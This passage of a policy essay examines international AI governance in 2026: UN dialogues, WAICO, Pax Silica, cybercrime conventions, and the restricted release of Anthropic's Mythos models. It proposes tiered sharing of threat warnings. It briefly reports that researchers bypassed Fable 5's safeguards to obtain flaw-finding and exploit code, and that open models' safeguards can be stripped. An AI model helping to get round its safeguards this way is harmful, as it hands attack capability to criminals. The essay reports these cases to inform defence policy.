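The South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, lists seven priorities in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). They include control over national data, a Global Fund on AI, technology transfer and open-source models. Only the last, a greater role in setting standards, mentions safety. Elsewhere in the statement, the South Centre asks for help building institutions that can test and verify AI systems. This is the closest either statement comes to requesting security capacity.

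The dialogue's mandate encouraged this emphasis, because the United Nations defines the capacity gaps for discussion in terms of access to AI applications, high-performance computing and related skills. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the statements and finds that access to the technology was the only theme on which countries might make real commitments. The statements contained very little about where governments could deal with AI's risks to peace and security.

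A statement for well over 100 governments contains only what they can all accept, and the same governments discuss security elsewhere, so it would be a mistake to conclude that poorer countries do not care about attacks. Two weeks after Geneva, UN members met in New York for a new permanent forum on cybersecurity between states. Its agenda covered threats, capacity-building and a directory of national contact points, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. El Salvador's ambassador chaired that meeting too. African police also reported a shortage of forensic tools to INTERPOL, which amounts to a demand for security capacity from officials who may have had no part in writing their country's AI statement.

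If donors respond to the Geneva requests as written, however, they will mostly pay for computing power and skills. A government that also wants a forensic laboratory would have to ask for one specifically.

### An organisation in Shanghai and a supply-chain group in Washington

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. They included China, Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. Fudan University (2026) reports that Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on July 31, which brings the total to at least 36.

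The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments, and suggested that China had so far built capacity abroad mainly by releasing open models. These models help a university in Tanzania, but they are also available to anyone who wants to remove their safeguards.

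WAICO does little against misuse at present, though its membership could become valuable. Beijing has more influence than Washington over several member governments. If members promised to preserve server records after an attack or to act against scam compounds, the promise would cover places that American police find hard to reach.

Pax Silica, which the US State Department coordinates, began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its June 2026 summit, including the European Union, Germany, Argentina, Kazakhstan and Panama, bringing the total to 24 signatories. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department then invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The agreements would fund a system to verify the origin of chips and minerals and speed them through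 customs, starting in Panama.

This could make it somewhat harder to smuggle the advanced chips that large developers need. It would barely affect fraudsters, who can run small models on ordinary computers, or hackers who rent machines by the hour. Many signatories seem instead to want reassurance from the group that they will keep their access to American frontier models. They became nervous after the American government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

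### The testing institutes

The network of government testing institutes works more directly on misuse than any other body concerned specifically with AI. Its founding members in 2024 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and in December 2025 renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety", which the Trump administration had already removed from the name of its own institute.

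Members compare methods and run joint tests. In one exercise they tested models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and in another they tested whether AI agents would leak data or help with fraud and hacking. When a developer fixes a closed model after such a test, countries without their own institute also benefit.

The network cannot order a developer to change anything, and China is not among its founders. Members can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, but they have no regular meeting where they can press its developer to test the next one before release. According to Tanner and colleagues, a Chinese government research academy used a UN-backed summit in July to launch its own international initiative on evaluating models.

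### Evidence from another country

The Convention on Cybercrime is more useful to criminal investigators, although it predates modern AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Budapest in 2001. About 80 states had joined by the end of 2025, including the United States, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria and most of Europe, but not China, Russia or India.

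Each member must make hacking and computer fraud crimes, give its police powers to secure electronic evidence, and run a contact point that answers other members at any hour. Suppose police in Ghana, a member, trace an attack on a hospital to an account with an American AI company. The case could then proceed in four steps:

1. The Ghanaian contact point asks its American counterpart to have the account's records preserved.
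2. The United States makes sure that the company keeps them for at least 60 days.
3. Ghana uses that time to send a formal request for the contents, such as prompts, login addresses and payment details.
4. The company has to keep the records until the American authorities decide on the request.

The evidence would then survive the long wait for an American reply, though the suspects would still have time to disappear. The procedure is equally useful if the attacker ran an open-weight model on a rented server, because the hosting company has records too. It yields nothing if the attacker ran the model on a laptop at home.

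A protocol that the Council of Europe opened in 2022 goes further by letting police in states that ratify it ask a foreign company directly for a subscriber's name and address. The Council also runs an office in Bucharest that trains police and judges in countries that have joined the convention or want to. This comes closer than Resolution 1540 did to combining a duty with help in meeting it. Nobody has measured how many attacks the convention prevents, and countries that join may already be more serious about cybercrime.

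The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime began as a Russian proposal. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and more than 60 states, including China, Russia and Britain, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The European Union also signed, but the United States did not. Investigators cannot use the convention until it takes effect, 90 days after the fortieth ratification. At the end of 2025 it was far short of that number.

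Once in force, the UN Convention against Cybercrime will offer much the same tools as the Budapest Convention, including urgent preservation of data and 24-hour contact points. Members will also share electronic evidence of any crime that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Its main advantage is that any state can join, so it could cover countries where scam gangs operate that have not joined the Budapest Convention.

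Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the UN convention because of that breadth. A government could set a four-year sentence for insulting its ruler or for a same-sex relationship, and ask another government for the suspect's messages. The convention allows a state to refuse if it has good grounds to believe the request is really meant to punish someone for their politics, religion or sex. But it does not require the state to refuse, and two repressive governments might willingly help each other. Critics also fear that prosecutors could use the convention's hacking offences against researchers who look for security flaws in good faith, which would weaken the defence against AI-assisted attacks.

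The Budapest Convention also covers electronic evidence of all kinds of crime, so the larger difference between it and the UN convention is who can join. A country outside the Council of Europe can join the Budapest Convention only if the existing members agree, whereas any state can join the UN convention. This openness makes the UN convention more useful against gangs but also more dangerous for dissidents.

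Neither convention would have helped in the hypothetical power cut in Texas. China is not a party to the older one, and the newer one would apply between China and the United States only after both had ratified it. The two countries have had a bilateral agreement on legal assistance since 2000, but Beijing suspended cooperation under it in August 2022, during the same dispute over Taiwan that stopped the drug talks.

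### The American objection

The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI on principle. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said "We totally reject global governance of AI" in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI policy must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. In his view, international bureaucracies slow the adoption of AI, and rules about speculative risks protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the market. He also warned that governments could use safety as an excuse for tyrannical control, and said the UN dialogue maintains an atmosphere of fear.

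The United States sent working-level officials to Geneva, but instead offers other countries American technology, with financing from four government agencies and a new World Bank fund. A "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers will help partner countries apply AI in areas such as medicine, farming and education. Kratsios promised secure infrastructure and protection for sensitive data, but nearly everything the United States offers builds capacity for development, much like what the Group of 77 requested.

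The United States' objection to regulating AI worldwide is partly convincing. Nearly 200 governments would take years to agree on rules for a technology that changes every few months, and repressive governments would help write them. But a government cannot enforce a local rule on a gang's server in another country. The United States has accepted this for ordinary cybercrime, since it has been bound by the Budapest Convention for almost two decades. It can therefore oppose worldwide AI regulation and still share evidence and train foreign police.

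### The Chinese case

China presents itself as the defender of the UN's role. Its ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, asked all parties to uphold the UN as the main channel and focus on capacity-building, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Jia defined digital sovereignty as each country's right to choose AI products independently, without having to take sides.

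The best argument for this position is that people more readily accept rules they helped write. A co-chair of the Geneva safety session cited the scientific panel's finding that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance.

The position also suits Beijing. Chinese companies offer cheap open models to countries that fear losing access to American ones, so these companies benefit when countries have the right to choose freely. A forum without binding powers also places no limits on the companies. China has also founded WAICO, a second channel in which it will probably have far more influence than in the General Assembly.

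### Two camps with separate tools

Tanner and colleagues describe a discussion in which participants worried that Pax Silica and WAICO would together harden the division between an American and a Chinese camp. They also thought the two countries might adopt different standards for AI agents. If each camp trains its partners to classify attacks, test models and record evidence in its own way, a warning from one camp could mean little in the other.

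Even friendly systems can give the same term different meanings. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a speaker from the technology company Infosys described trying to match AI rules automatically. "Transparency" in an international standard meant that a company could explain its model, while in EU law it meant that the company kept logs and other evidence. Response teams could similarly misunderstand each other's use of "incident".

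If ten countries each use their own format for incident reports, they need 45 translations, one for each pair. If each country translates between its own format and a common one, they need only ten. Two camps that each used a single format would need one translation between them, so this division could be technically simpler than today's mix of formats. The greater obstacle would be political, because an official in one camp might see warning the other as helping a rival.

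The camps remain open so far. El Salvador and Costa Rica joined Pax Silica in June and played leading roles in the UN dialogue in July. More than 100 UN members belonged to neither camp at the end of July, even if every EU member counts as part of Pax Silica.

Costa Rica wants governments to agree on "minimal viable interoperability" before the next dialogue: shared terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documents, incident reports that different systems can read, and tests in many languages. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that the UN process cannot bind the United States or China but can help other countries align their rules and safety standards.

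This seems right for incident reports, which two response teams can exchange without permission from either power. It is less encouraging about the supply of dangerous models, because the companies that build them are mostly not in the countries that the UN can align. The UN may also be too slow to manage an emergency. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) doubts that UN institutions could raise the alarm about a sudden AI crisis and organise a response. National teams would do better to warn one another directly and use the UN only to agree on a format for these warnings.

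### Putting misuse on the UN's agenda

In the Brookings collection, Zheng Lefeng proposes putting the misuse of AI by non-state actors on the UN's agenda. An early opportunity is the second session of the Global Dialogue on AI, which the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will lead in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. The two ambassadors must also lead talks between governments on common priorities for AI governance, and those talks will feed into a wider UN review that September, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

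The dialogue's mandate excludes military uses of AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, but criminal misuse would fit under its existing theme of safe and secure AI. Zheng's proposal would also give developing countries a reason to ask explicitly for security capacity. If the common priorities included fraud and attacks on hospitals, these countries could ask for investigators or a response team as naturally as for computing power. The dialogue may have little time for this, because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session.

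The Security Council has more power because it can impose duties on every UN member. On September 23, 2026, it held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which organised the meeting, argued that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in computing, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses, a concern close to Zheng's. But Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the NYU Center on International Cooperation reports.

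A resolution that only required governments to criminalise AI-assisted terrorism and preserve evidence of it might avoid that objection, because it would regulate attackers, not AI developers. The United States and China can each veto any resolution, so they would have to agree on the text first, much as the permanent members did before Resolution 1540.

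## How widely to share decisions, knowledge and powerful models

People who ask for an "inclusive" arrangement may want a say in the rules, knowledge of the threats or access to the models, and an arrangement can provide some of these without the others. Suppose the permanent members of the Security Council wrote a resolution on AI-assisted terrorism among themselves. It would bind 188 other governments, most of which had no hand in the text, and those governments could fairly call the process exclusive. But they might still get the same warnings about attacks as the permanent members, and their hospitals might use the same AI tools to protect themselves.

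A country can have a say in decisions, knowledge of threats or access to powerful models without having the other two. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview early in 2026, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, but Anthropic decided who else could use it. A small state can speak in the UN's dialogue on AI and still learn of a new attack from the news. A clinic that has never heard of Mythos may benefit from it by installing a security update that fixes a flaw the model found.

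Sharing decisions, knowledge and powerful models also carries different risks. Giving more countries a vote makes agreement harder. Sending a warning to more countries makes them safer, until it reaches an attacker. Before giving someone access to a powerful model, a company has to judge whether they are a defender or a thief. A good reason for restricting attack code to a few engineers therefore doesn't justify letting only a few governments write the rules.

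### The case for a small group

Small groups agree more easily. If each government independently had a 95% chance of accepting a draft, two governments would both accept it 90% of the time, and ten would all accept it 60% of the time. All 193 members of the United Nations would accept it about once in 20,000 attempts. Real governments negotiate in blocs and keep changing the draft until it passes, so the UN does reach agreements. But negotiators often reach them by removing whatever somebody dislikes. The AI dialogue that the General Assembly created by consensus has no powers.

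The reply is that a quick agreement may not protect people quickly. Two governments can settle rules for their own companies, but they cannot order a raid in a third country or inspect its laboratories. They can also be slow when they distrust each other, as Washington and Beijing were in 2026.

Small groups also keep secrets better. If each member had a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% with ten members, 64% with 50 and 98% with 200. This assumes that members are equally likely to leak and do so independently, but some real cases also suggest that wider sharing raises the risk. In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, around the time Microsoft was giving security companies advance notice of the fixes. Microsoft reportedly investigated whether one of those companies had leaked the information,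 though nobody has publicly proved that one did.

Microsoft responded by no longer sending working attack code to companies in countries, including China, whose laws require companies to report flaws to the government. Those companies would instead get a general written description at the same time as the fix. Microsoft reduced the danger by changing what it sent, without expelling anyone. The risk of leaks is therefore a good reason to limit dangerous details, but a much weaker reason to withhold all warnings.

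The last argument is about responsibility. Kyle Chan, in the collection by Chan and colleagues, writes that the United States and China have a "unique capacity and responsibility" because their laboratories develop most of the best models. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, goes further. According to aisafetychina's summary, it believes that only these two countries have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead the world towards an effective framework.

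Responsibility for a danger does not bring a right to decide alone how much of it others should bear. A dam's owner has the main duty to maintain it, but people living below it still have a claim to know its condition and to influence how full the owner keeps it. Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng both accept that the two powers have a special responsibility, and both want other countries involved. The two powers probably do have that responsibility, but it is a stronger reason for them to begin cooperation than to keep it between themselves.

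### The case for including everyone

Rules against attackers depend on officials in many countries, who can refuse to cooperate. In 2007, Indonesia withheld samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus from WHO because foreign companies used such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia feared it could not afford. Four years later, WHO's members agreed that companies using the flu-sharing system would contribute money, vaccines or other help in return. Rich countries needed Indonesia's samples even though its vaccine industry could not match theirs. In an AI-assisted attack, they might similarly need a server's records or a suspect's laptop held in another country.

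However, governments sometimes obey rules they did not write. The Financial Action Task Force has got many of them to pass laws by putting countries on a public list. It has had less success in making those laws work. A police force that resents a foreign request can also answer it slowly without openly refusing.

A second reason to include many countries is that those outside an agreement can become havens, though a country can shelter only activities for which it has the means. Most countries have no AI developer near the frontier, so an agreement on frontier models might cover nearly all suppliers with a dozen members. An agreement on laboratories would need far more members, because ordinary biological equipment is sold almost everywhere. Membership also does little to stop a country from becoming a haven if its officials profit from the crime.

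Excluding countries from powerful models can also slow their defence. Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* reports an International Monetary Fund warning that emerging and developing countries "may be disproportionately exposed" to attackers looking for weak defences. If those countries cannot use the best models, they may find flaws in their own systems later than criminals do. The counterargument is that a government with nobody to install fixes gains little from a tool that finds more flaws, while every new account gives a thief another way to access the model.

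As for development, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, argue for a system centred on the UN. They say that technological blockades have not effectively restricted the spread of AI and may weaken the countries that impose them. Contributors included staff of Alibaba, Tencent and ZTE, Chinese companies with an interest in looser American controls. Chinese open-weight models follow the frontier quickly, which supports the claim about spread, but nobody can observe how fast they would have followed without American restrictions on chips.

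### Breadth, depth and joining in stages

Cooperation theory treats part of this dispute as a trade-off between an agreement's breadth (how many states are in it) and its depth (how far it changes what they would otherwise have done). A large founding group usually includes some reluctant states, which tend to negotiate for weaker rules.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that the order in which states join can reduce this trade-off. A small group of states keen on cooperation can set demanding rules, then admit others as they become willing to accept those rules. The resulting agreement can be deeper than one of the same size that all members joined at the start.

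A hypothetical case shows one way this can happen. Five states rate possible rules for AI companies from 0 (no duties) to 10 (very strict). The strictest rules they would propose are rated 9, 8, 5, 4 and 1. Members of the agreement share threat warnings. To receive them, an outsider would accept a rule up to three points stricter than its own proposal.

| How the agreement forms | Members | Strictness of the rule |
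|---|---|---|
| All five negotiate together, each with a veto | 5 | 1 |
| The two keenest states start | 2 | 8 |
| The state that proposed 5 joins to get the warnings | 3 | 8 |
| The state that proposed 4 joins after aid makes compliance cheaper | 4 | 8 |

At a founding conference, a reluctant state can hold out for a weaker rule because the others need its signature. Once the agreement exists, the same state must choose between accepting the rule as it stands and receiving no warnings. The European Union grew in a similar way, from six founders to 27 members, and candidates must adopt its existing law before they join.

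The main objection is that late joiners had no part in writing the rules. The fourth state in the example accepts a rule it would never have proposed, because staying outside is worse. That is close to coercion if the founders withhold warnings they could easily share. Founders may also write rules to suit their own companies, such as by requiring safety tests that only large laboratories can afford. Officials who regard a rule as foreign have less reason to enforce it when nobody is checking.

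The founders could address this by letting later members vote on changes, but they would risk losing depth. Suppose that aid raises the fourth state's proposal from 4 to 5, that the fifth state also joins, and that a simple majority can rewrite the rule. The five states now favour 9, 8, 5, 5 and 1, so a majority would prefer 5 to the existing 8. A rule of 5 that all five governments helped to write and try to enforce could still do more good than a rule of 8 that three of them evade.

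Joining in stages also leaves a gap in coverage while some states remain outside. That may be tolerable for rules on frontier developers, since the fifth state to join probably has none, but it's a serious weakness in biosecurity, where an attacker needs only one badly supervised laboratory.

### A promise to share and a club that restricts

Both kinds of arrangement have dealt with biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop or hold them. It has nearly 190 members but no inspectors, and a plan to add checks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected it. Article III forbids members to help anyone else obtain the weapons. In Article X, members promise "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful purposes.

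The Australia Group is much smaller, with 42 countries and the European Union as members. It began in 1985 as a meeting of fifteen governments, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly from imported ingredients, and later extended its work to biology. Members agree on lists of pathogens, chemicals and equipment, such as large fermenters, and require a licence to export anything listed. If one member refuses a sale, the others consult it before approving a similar one. These commitments are not legally binding.

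Iran, Cuba and other critics say that a private club is overriding a promise in a treaty, and that controls on such equipment hold back medicine and industry in poorer countries. The group's members reply that Article III obliges them to be careful and that they refuse very few requests. Both sides may be right, because refusal figures leave out buyers who expected a long wait for a licence and never applied.

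The group's standards have spread well beyond its founders. India, long a critic, aligned its export lists with the group's and joined in 2018. China is not a member, but in 2002 it adopted controls on biological exports that closely resembled the group's. This spread is roughly what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would predict. But the resentment has also lasted. In 2021 China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses of technology that objected to undue restrictions on exports to developing countries, and most Western governments voted against it.

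Nobody knows how many attacks the export controls have prevented. They are limited against non-state actors because export licences do not cover what those actors buy at home. Japan already belonged to the export-control group when a Japanese sect, Aum Shinrikyo, made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people.

In biology, the promise of help and the restrictions belong to different institutions, so critics can keep citing one against the other. The founders of an AI arrangement could avoid some of this dispute by having one body handle both. That body could publish how many requests its members refused, how long the decisions took, and what the refused applicants received instead.

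### Who got Claude Mythos

The release of Mythos in 2026 raised the same dispute over software. The dispute was about defensive access, meaning access to a powerful model, or to what it finds, to protect one's own systems.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing |
| June 2 | Anthropic says it will add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
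| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | The American government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic turns them off for everyone |
| June 26 | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| September | The European Commission confirms that the EU's cybersecurity agency is testing Mythos 5 |
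| November 9 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.2 to organisations that pass its checks |

The launch partners Anthropic named were all American, among them Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic writes in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose partners for whom a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic. It estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. The June group added power, water and healthcare organisations.

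This is a sensible way to ration access if the aim is to repair widely used software, since users everywhere can install the repairs. It does little for software that only one organisation uses. A tax office in a poor country that runs its own programs, for example, would have had to wait, even though nobody else was going to check them. Anthropic itself thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the 200 partners were 0.1% of them.

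European institutions also waited. According to IAPP, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI, by contrast, offered the European Commission access to its new model. The Next Web reports that the European Central Bank called euro-area banks together after learning that Mythos had found flaws in financial software that many of them used. In July the central bank asked the largest of these banks to submit plans by the end of October for dealing with AI-enabled attacks (Linklaters, 2026).

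At the start of June, ENISA was about to become the first EU body with access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on the conditions, including how much of the EU's systems Anthropic could see. The Commission confirmed that testing had begun in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not have, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

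Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to twelve months from June to build models of this class. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed comparably to Mythos 5 in British tests, came out in October. ENISA therefore got about one month of the head start that the restricted release was supposed to give defenders.

### What the American cutoff did

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the June 12 order covered foreign nationals both abroad and inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check customers' nationality immediately, so it cut off Americans too, and American defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks.

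An official told Axios that the government acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards (Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. It also reports that Anthropic then found that less capable models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same flaws. If so, attackers could get the same help elsewhere, and the order withheld only the two models' other capabilities, many of them useful to defenders.

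Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government also had to act before anyone knew how broadly the method worked, and a general way around Fable 5's safeguards could have given every user something close to Mythos 5. One good result of the pressure was that Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests.

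Foreigners regained access more slowly than Americans did. When the government lifted the controls on June 30, it was still negotiating with Anthropic over Glasswing's international partners. Two weeks later, Seers reported in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* that British banks could not use the model and that a government adviser wanted Britain to build its own AI capabilities. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official responsible for technological sovereignty, also called the cutoff a "wake-up call".

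Even before the order, foreign diplomats were complaining to Cameron Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, because they saw Glasswing as an American project. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) compares the episode with Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. President Barack Obama responded to those disclosures by assuring Americans that one programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. The EU's highest court has since struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

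By Kerry's count, some 46 governments are now paying for about 135 "sovereign AI" projects. The cutoff strengthened the argument for these projects, though it did not cause them all, since many must have begun before June. If some succeed, the number of capable developers outside any agreement between Washington and Beijing will grow. A restriction meant to limit who has a dangerous ability could therefore lead more countries to build it.

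At the G7 summit in June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed privileged access for a larger group of "trusted partners", according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. Partners can easily lose such access. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a telecommunications company in South Korea, an ally. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that sudden changes in US policy undercut safety and governance worldwide.

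### Restriction without exclusion

The security case for restricting Mythos is still strong. Anthropic says the model can find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In June, the company said no developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of such abilities. A thief needs to break into only one customer's account to get access, and defenders need time to install patches. Restrictions introduced only after proof of harm would come too late to prevent that harm.

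In aisafetychina's summary, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warns against leaving the rules for AI to "a closed club of a few technological powers" and wants developing countries to take part. Cai adds that "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification" for government controls on civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Qi also opposes "technological exclusion" and asks that restrictions be proportionate, targeting defined high-risk uses and leaving room for lawful ones. Qi wants governments to put more effort into institutions and safeguards than into limiting the spread of AI generally.

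Both scholars work in China, which American controls are meant to hold back, so their principles suit Beijing. The principles are still reasonable, and they allow a restricted release like the one in April. Neither scholar argues that anyone who asks should get a model with few safeguards. Cai lists cyberattacks among the high-risk subjects on which countries should cooperate, and Qi's examples include attacks on hospitals and banks.

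The sharper disagreement is over how to choose who gets access. The June order sorted people by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone intends harm. Under it, a criminal in Ohio could have kept using Fable 5 while a hospital engineer in Nairobi could not. In its present programmes, Anthropic considers what an organisation does and how well it protects its systems. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

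Vetting organisations by purpose is slower than selecting them by nationality and can also lead to mistakes. A well-known American bank can prove its identity more easily than a small response team in Togo, so unless such teams get help, both methods may select much the same organisations. Governments may also have good reasons to refuse some foreign organisations, such as those that must pass what they learn to an intelligence service.

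A restriction is easiest to defend while attackers cannot get the same ability elsewhere and defenders are using the time to prepare. The April release met both conditions fairly well for widely used software. By November, when people could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the case for keeping Mythos 5 from a foreign hospital was much weaker. CEPA made a similar point about Fable 5 during the June dispute, noting that many Chinese systems have fewer safeguards and are beyond the reach of American export controls. A time limit that could be renewed only with new evidence would keep such a restriction from outlasting its purpose.

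### Three levels of sharing

An arrangement could set a different breadth for each thing it shares.

| Level | Who takes part | What they get | What they owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties and help | Every state | A vote on the duties, and money and training to meet them | Laws against misuse, screening of DNA orders, preservation of evidence |
| Threat warnings | Any state with a contact point that has passed a practice alert | What to look for, what to repair and by when | A prompt answer, a report of local cases, and silence until the agreed date |
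| Hazardous detail | The few who need it to build a defence | Attack code, dangerous sequences or a model with few safeguards | Strong security, outside checks and an end date |

Response teams already do something similar with their Traffic Light Protocol, in which a sender marks a message red, amber, green or clear to show how far the recipient may share it. Qi's comparison with public health is helpful for the middle level. In public health, early-warning networks connect national authorities, laboratories, international organisations and companies, so a warning does not have to pass through a single government.

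States could qualify for the warnings by passing the practice alert, whatever their alliances. A country that failed would be entitled to training, which would link the warnings to the duties and help that all states share. States would still be admitted in stages, but every state would have voted on the duties, which partly answers the complaint of late joiners.

Choosing the few who see hazardous detail will cause the most resentment. If one government decides alone, a repeat of June 2026 is likely. A panel that includes members from countries without a frontier developer could review refusals. It would need to see the reasons for a refusal but not the dangerous material.

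### A redesigned toxin

A Microsoft-led team found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that DNA suppliers' screening software no longer recognised them. The team told governments and screening companies about the weakness before publishing the work in 2025. It then left the most dangerous data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an organisation in Geneva that decides which researchers may see them.

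In the tiered arrangement, the makers of screening software would receive the redesigned sequences and update their programs. Contact points around the world would learn only the date by which suppliers must install the update and the kinds of order to report. This information would not help an attacker much. Suppliers would have to comply because every state accepts the duty to screen.

The weak point is still suppliers in countries that have not yet passed a screening law and have no contact point. For this threat, spending money on the broadest level would probably improve safety more than taking further care over who sees the sequences.

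How widely to share information also changes if someone releases a pathogen. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and within days WHO had posted a German team's instructions for a test. Keeping that genome among a few laboratories would have been disastrous. With an engineered virus, however, the full genome could also serve as a recipe for the next attacker. A common type of laboratory test needs only short stretches of the genome, so officials could publish those at once and give the whole sequence to vaccine developers. This would later make it harder to track how the virus changes, because laboratories need whole genomes to do that.

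A small group of countries would also depend on the countries outside it for pathogen samples. A country that expects no vaccine in return may withhold its samples, as Indonesia did with H5N1 bird flu in 2007.

### A flaw in hospital software

Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use in 100 countries. The manufacturer and a few testers get the details and write a fix. The remaining question is whether to warn each country's national contact point two days before the fix comes out.

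In a hypothetical case, attackers need three days to turn a published software patch into an attack. Without advance notice, hospitals in a country with a small response team take an average of 20 days to install the patch, which leaves them exposed for 17 days. With two days' notice, the team can have staff ready and the hospitals finish in ten days, which cuts their exposure to seven.

If each contact point has a 0.1% chance of leaking the warning, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 10%. A leaked warning that only names the program might let attackers finish two days sooner. That adds an average of 0.2 days to the slower hospitals' exposure, much less than the ten days saved. The leak doesn't affect hospitals that update automatically on the first day.

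A warning that contained working attack code would do much more harm if it leaked, because criminals could strike two days before any repair existed, when even the best-run hospitals would be defenceless. The code would not help a contact point telephone hospitals any faster. It is therefore right to share the warning widely but the technical detail with only a few recipients. Microsoft changed what it sent to its partners for the same reason.

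The arrangement works less well for a program that a single health ministry wrote for its own use. No manufacturer will search it for flaws, so the ministry needs access to a capable model or to someone who can run one. It could let a vetted foreign team examine the program, but that team would see how the country's medical records work. Much the same concern arose in ENISA's talks with Anthropic. Or the ministry could run an open-weight model on its own machines. That model would be a few months behind the best ones and equally available to criminals, but neither the US nor the Chinese government could switch it off.
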